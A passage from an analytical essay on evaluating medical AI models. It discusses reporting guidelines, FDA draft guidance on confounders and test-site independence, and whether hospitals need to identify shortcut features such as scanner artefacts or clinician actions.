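Reporting guidelines set out what researchers should include in a paper. According to *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for prediction models, covers the description of the test data, uncertainty in the results, discrimination (how well the model separates patients with and without the condition), calibration (whether predicted risks match actual frequencies) and decision thresholds. *TRIAGE* adds that TRIPOD-AI and STARD-AI, a guideline for diagnostic studies, require authors to explain where their data came from and under what conditions their accuracy claims apply. These details would help a reader notice that two datasets share a likely shortcut, but researchers can supply all of them without testing for any shortcut.

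The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical models as devices. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, warns that a model may learn irrelevant features if, for example, all the diseased patients were imaged with the same instrument, or if photographs of melanoma include a ruler. It adds that such spurious correlations are particularly hard to identify when the validation data contain the same confounders as the development data.

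FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from sites that supplied no development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that manufacturers keep the test data from the developers and report results by clinical site, equipment, disease variables, patient characteristics and other relevant confounding factors. For example, a manufacturer that suspects its model relies on chest drains could treat them as a confounding factor and report results with and without them. An overall score from three hospitals could still hide this shortcut, so detecting it depends largely on whether the manufacturer thinks to check for it.

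The draft also covers part of what Youssef and colleagues want. It says manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring devices after sale, because tests before sale may not control every risk. But the FDA generally does not require them to submit such a plan under the 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to ones already on the market. The FDA may require a plan as a condition of premarket approval, a stricter route.

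These recommendations are not binding, and the document was still a draft in July 2026. FDA has put it on the B-list of its agenda for final guidance, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is already final. The law firm Knobbe explains that a manufacturer uses such a plan to describe which changes it will make to a device and how it will assess them. The plan could cover retraining on local data, and the assessment could include a direct test for shortcuts that retraining might introduce.

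In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. He could link only 34 of the 1,357 to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

### Whether evaluators need to know the cause

If recurring local checks show that a model works, a hospital may see no reason to ask which features the model uses. Youssef and colleagues' argument implies this view, although they do not discuss shortcuts. The view has some merit. The Urdu example shows how hard it can be to establish a cause even when the failure is obvious, and a hospital that waits for an explanation may go without a useful model. A feature that would be a shortcut elsewhere may also predict reliably in one hospital for years.

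Others hold that performance alone is not enough. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* stresses that a headline score does not show what evidence a model used. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) takes a middle position, asking researchers to document the conditions under which a model fails, which does not always require knowing why it fails.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes a hard case for the performance-only view. It cites results from about 42.9 million hospitalisations, in which models used only administrative data and records of the care team's actions. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, they came close to the published performance of models that used full patient records. Such a model may flag a patient as in danger because doctors have already started to act. Since doctors at that hospital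 will go on responding to sick patients, the model could pass every local check and still give no useful warning before they notice the problem.

A defender of local validation could reply that the hospital used the wrong test. A model meant to give early warning should be tested only on information recorded before the staff suspected anything, and a model that depends on their actions would then do badly. This reply is correct, and such a test does not require anyone to look inside the model. But the hospital has to suspect the shortcut before it knows to restrict the test this way. Evaluators therefore need a list of possible shortcuts more than they need confirmation of which one the model uses.

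Knowing the cause of a failure matters more when someone has to repair the model. If the Urdu classifier relies on length, its developers could train it on articles of matched length. If its threshold is wrong, they could adjust it without retraining. Matching the lengths would do little to fix a classifier that reacts to unfamiliar topics.

The cause also matters when errors do serious harm before a local check can detect them. Suppose a hospital's model finds 85 percent of collapsed lungs, and a new scanner reduces this to 65 percent. The hospital would need about 50 confirmed cases to reliably distinguish this drop from chance. At two cases a day, that takes 25 days, during which the model misses about ten more patients than it would have with the old scanner. If the evaluators had known that the model relied on a feature of the old scanner's images, they could have tested it on the new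 scanner's images before the hospital switched.
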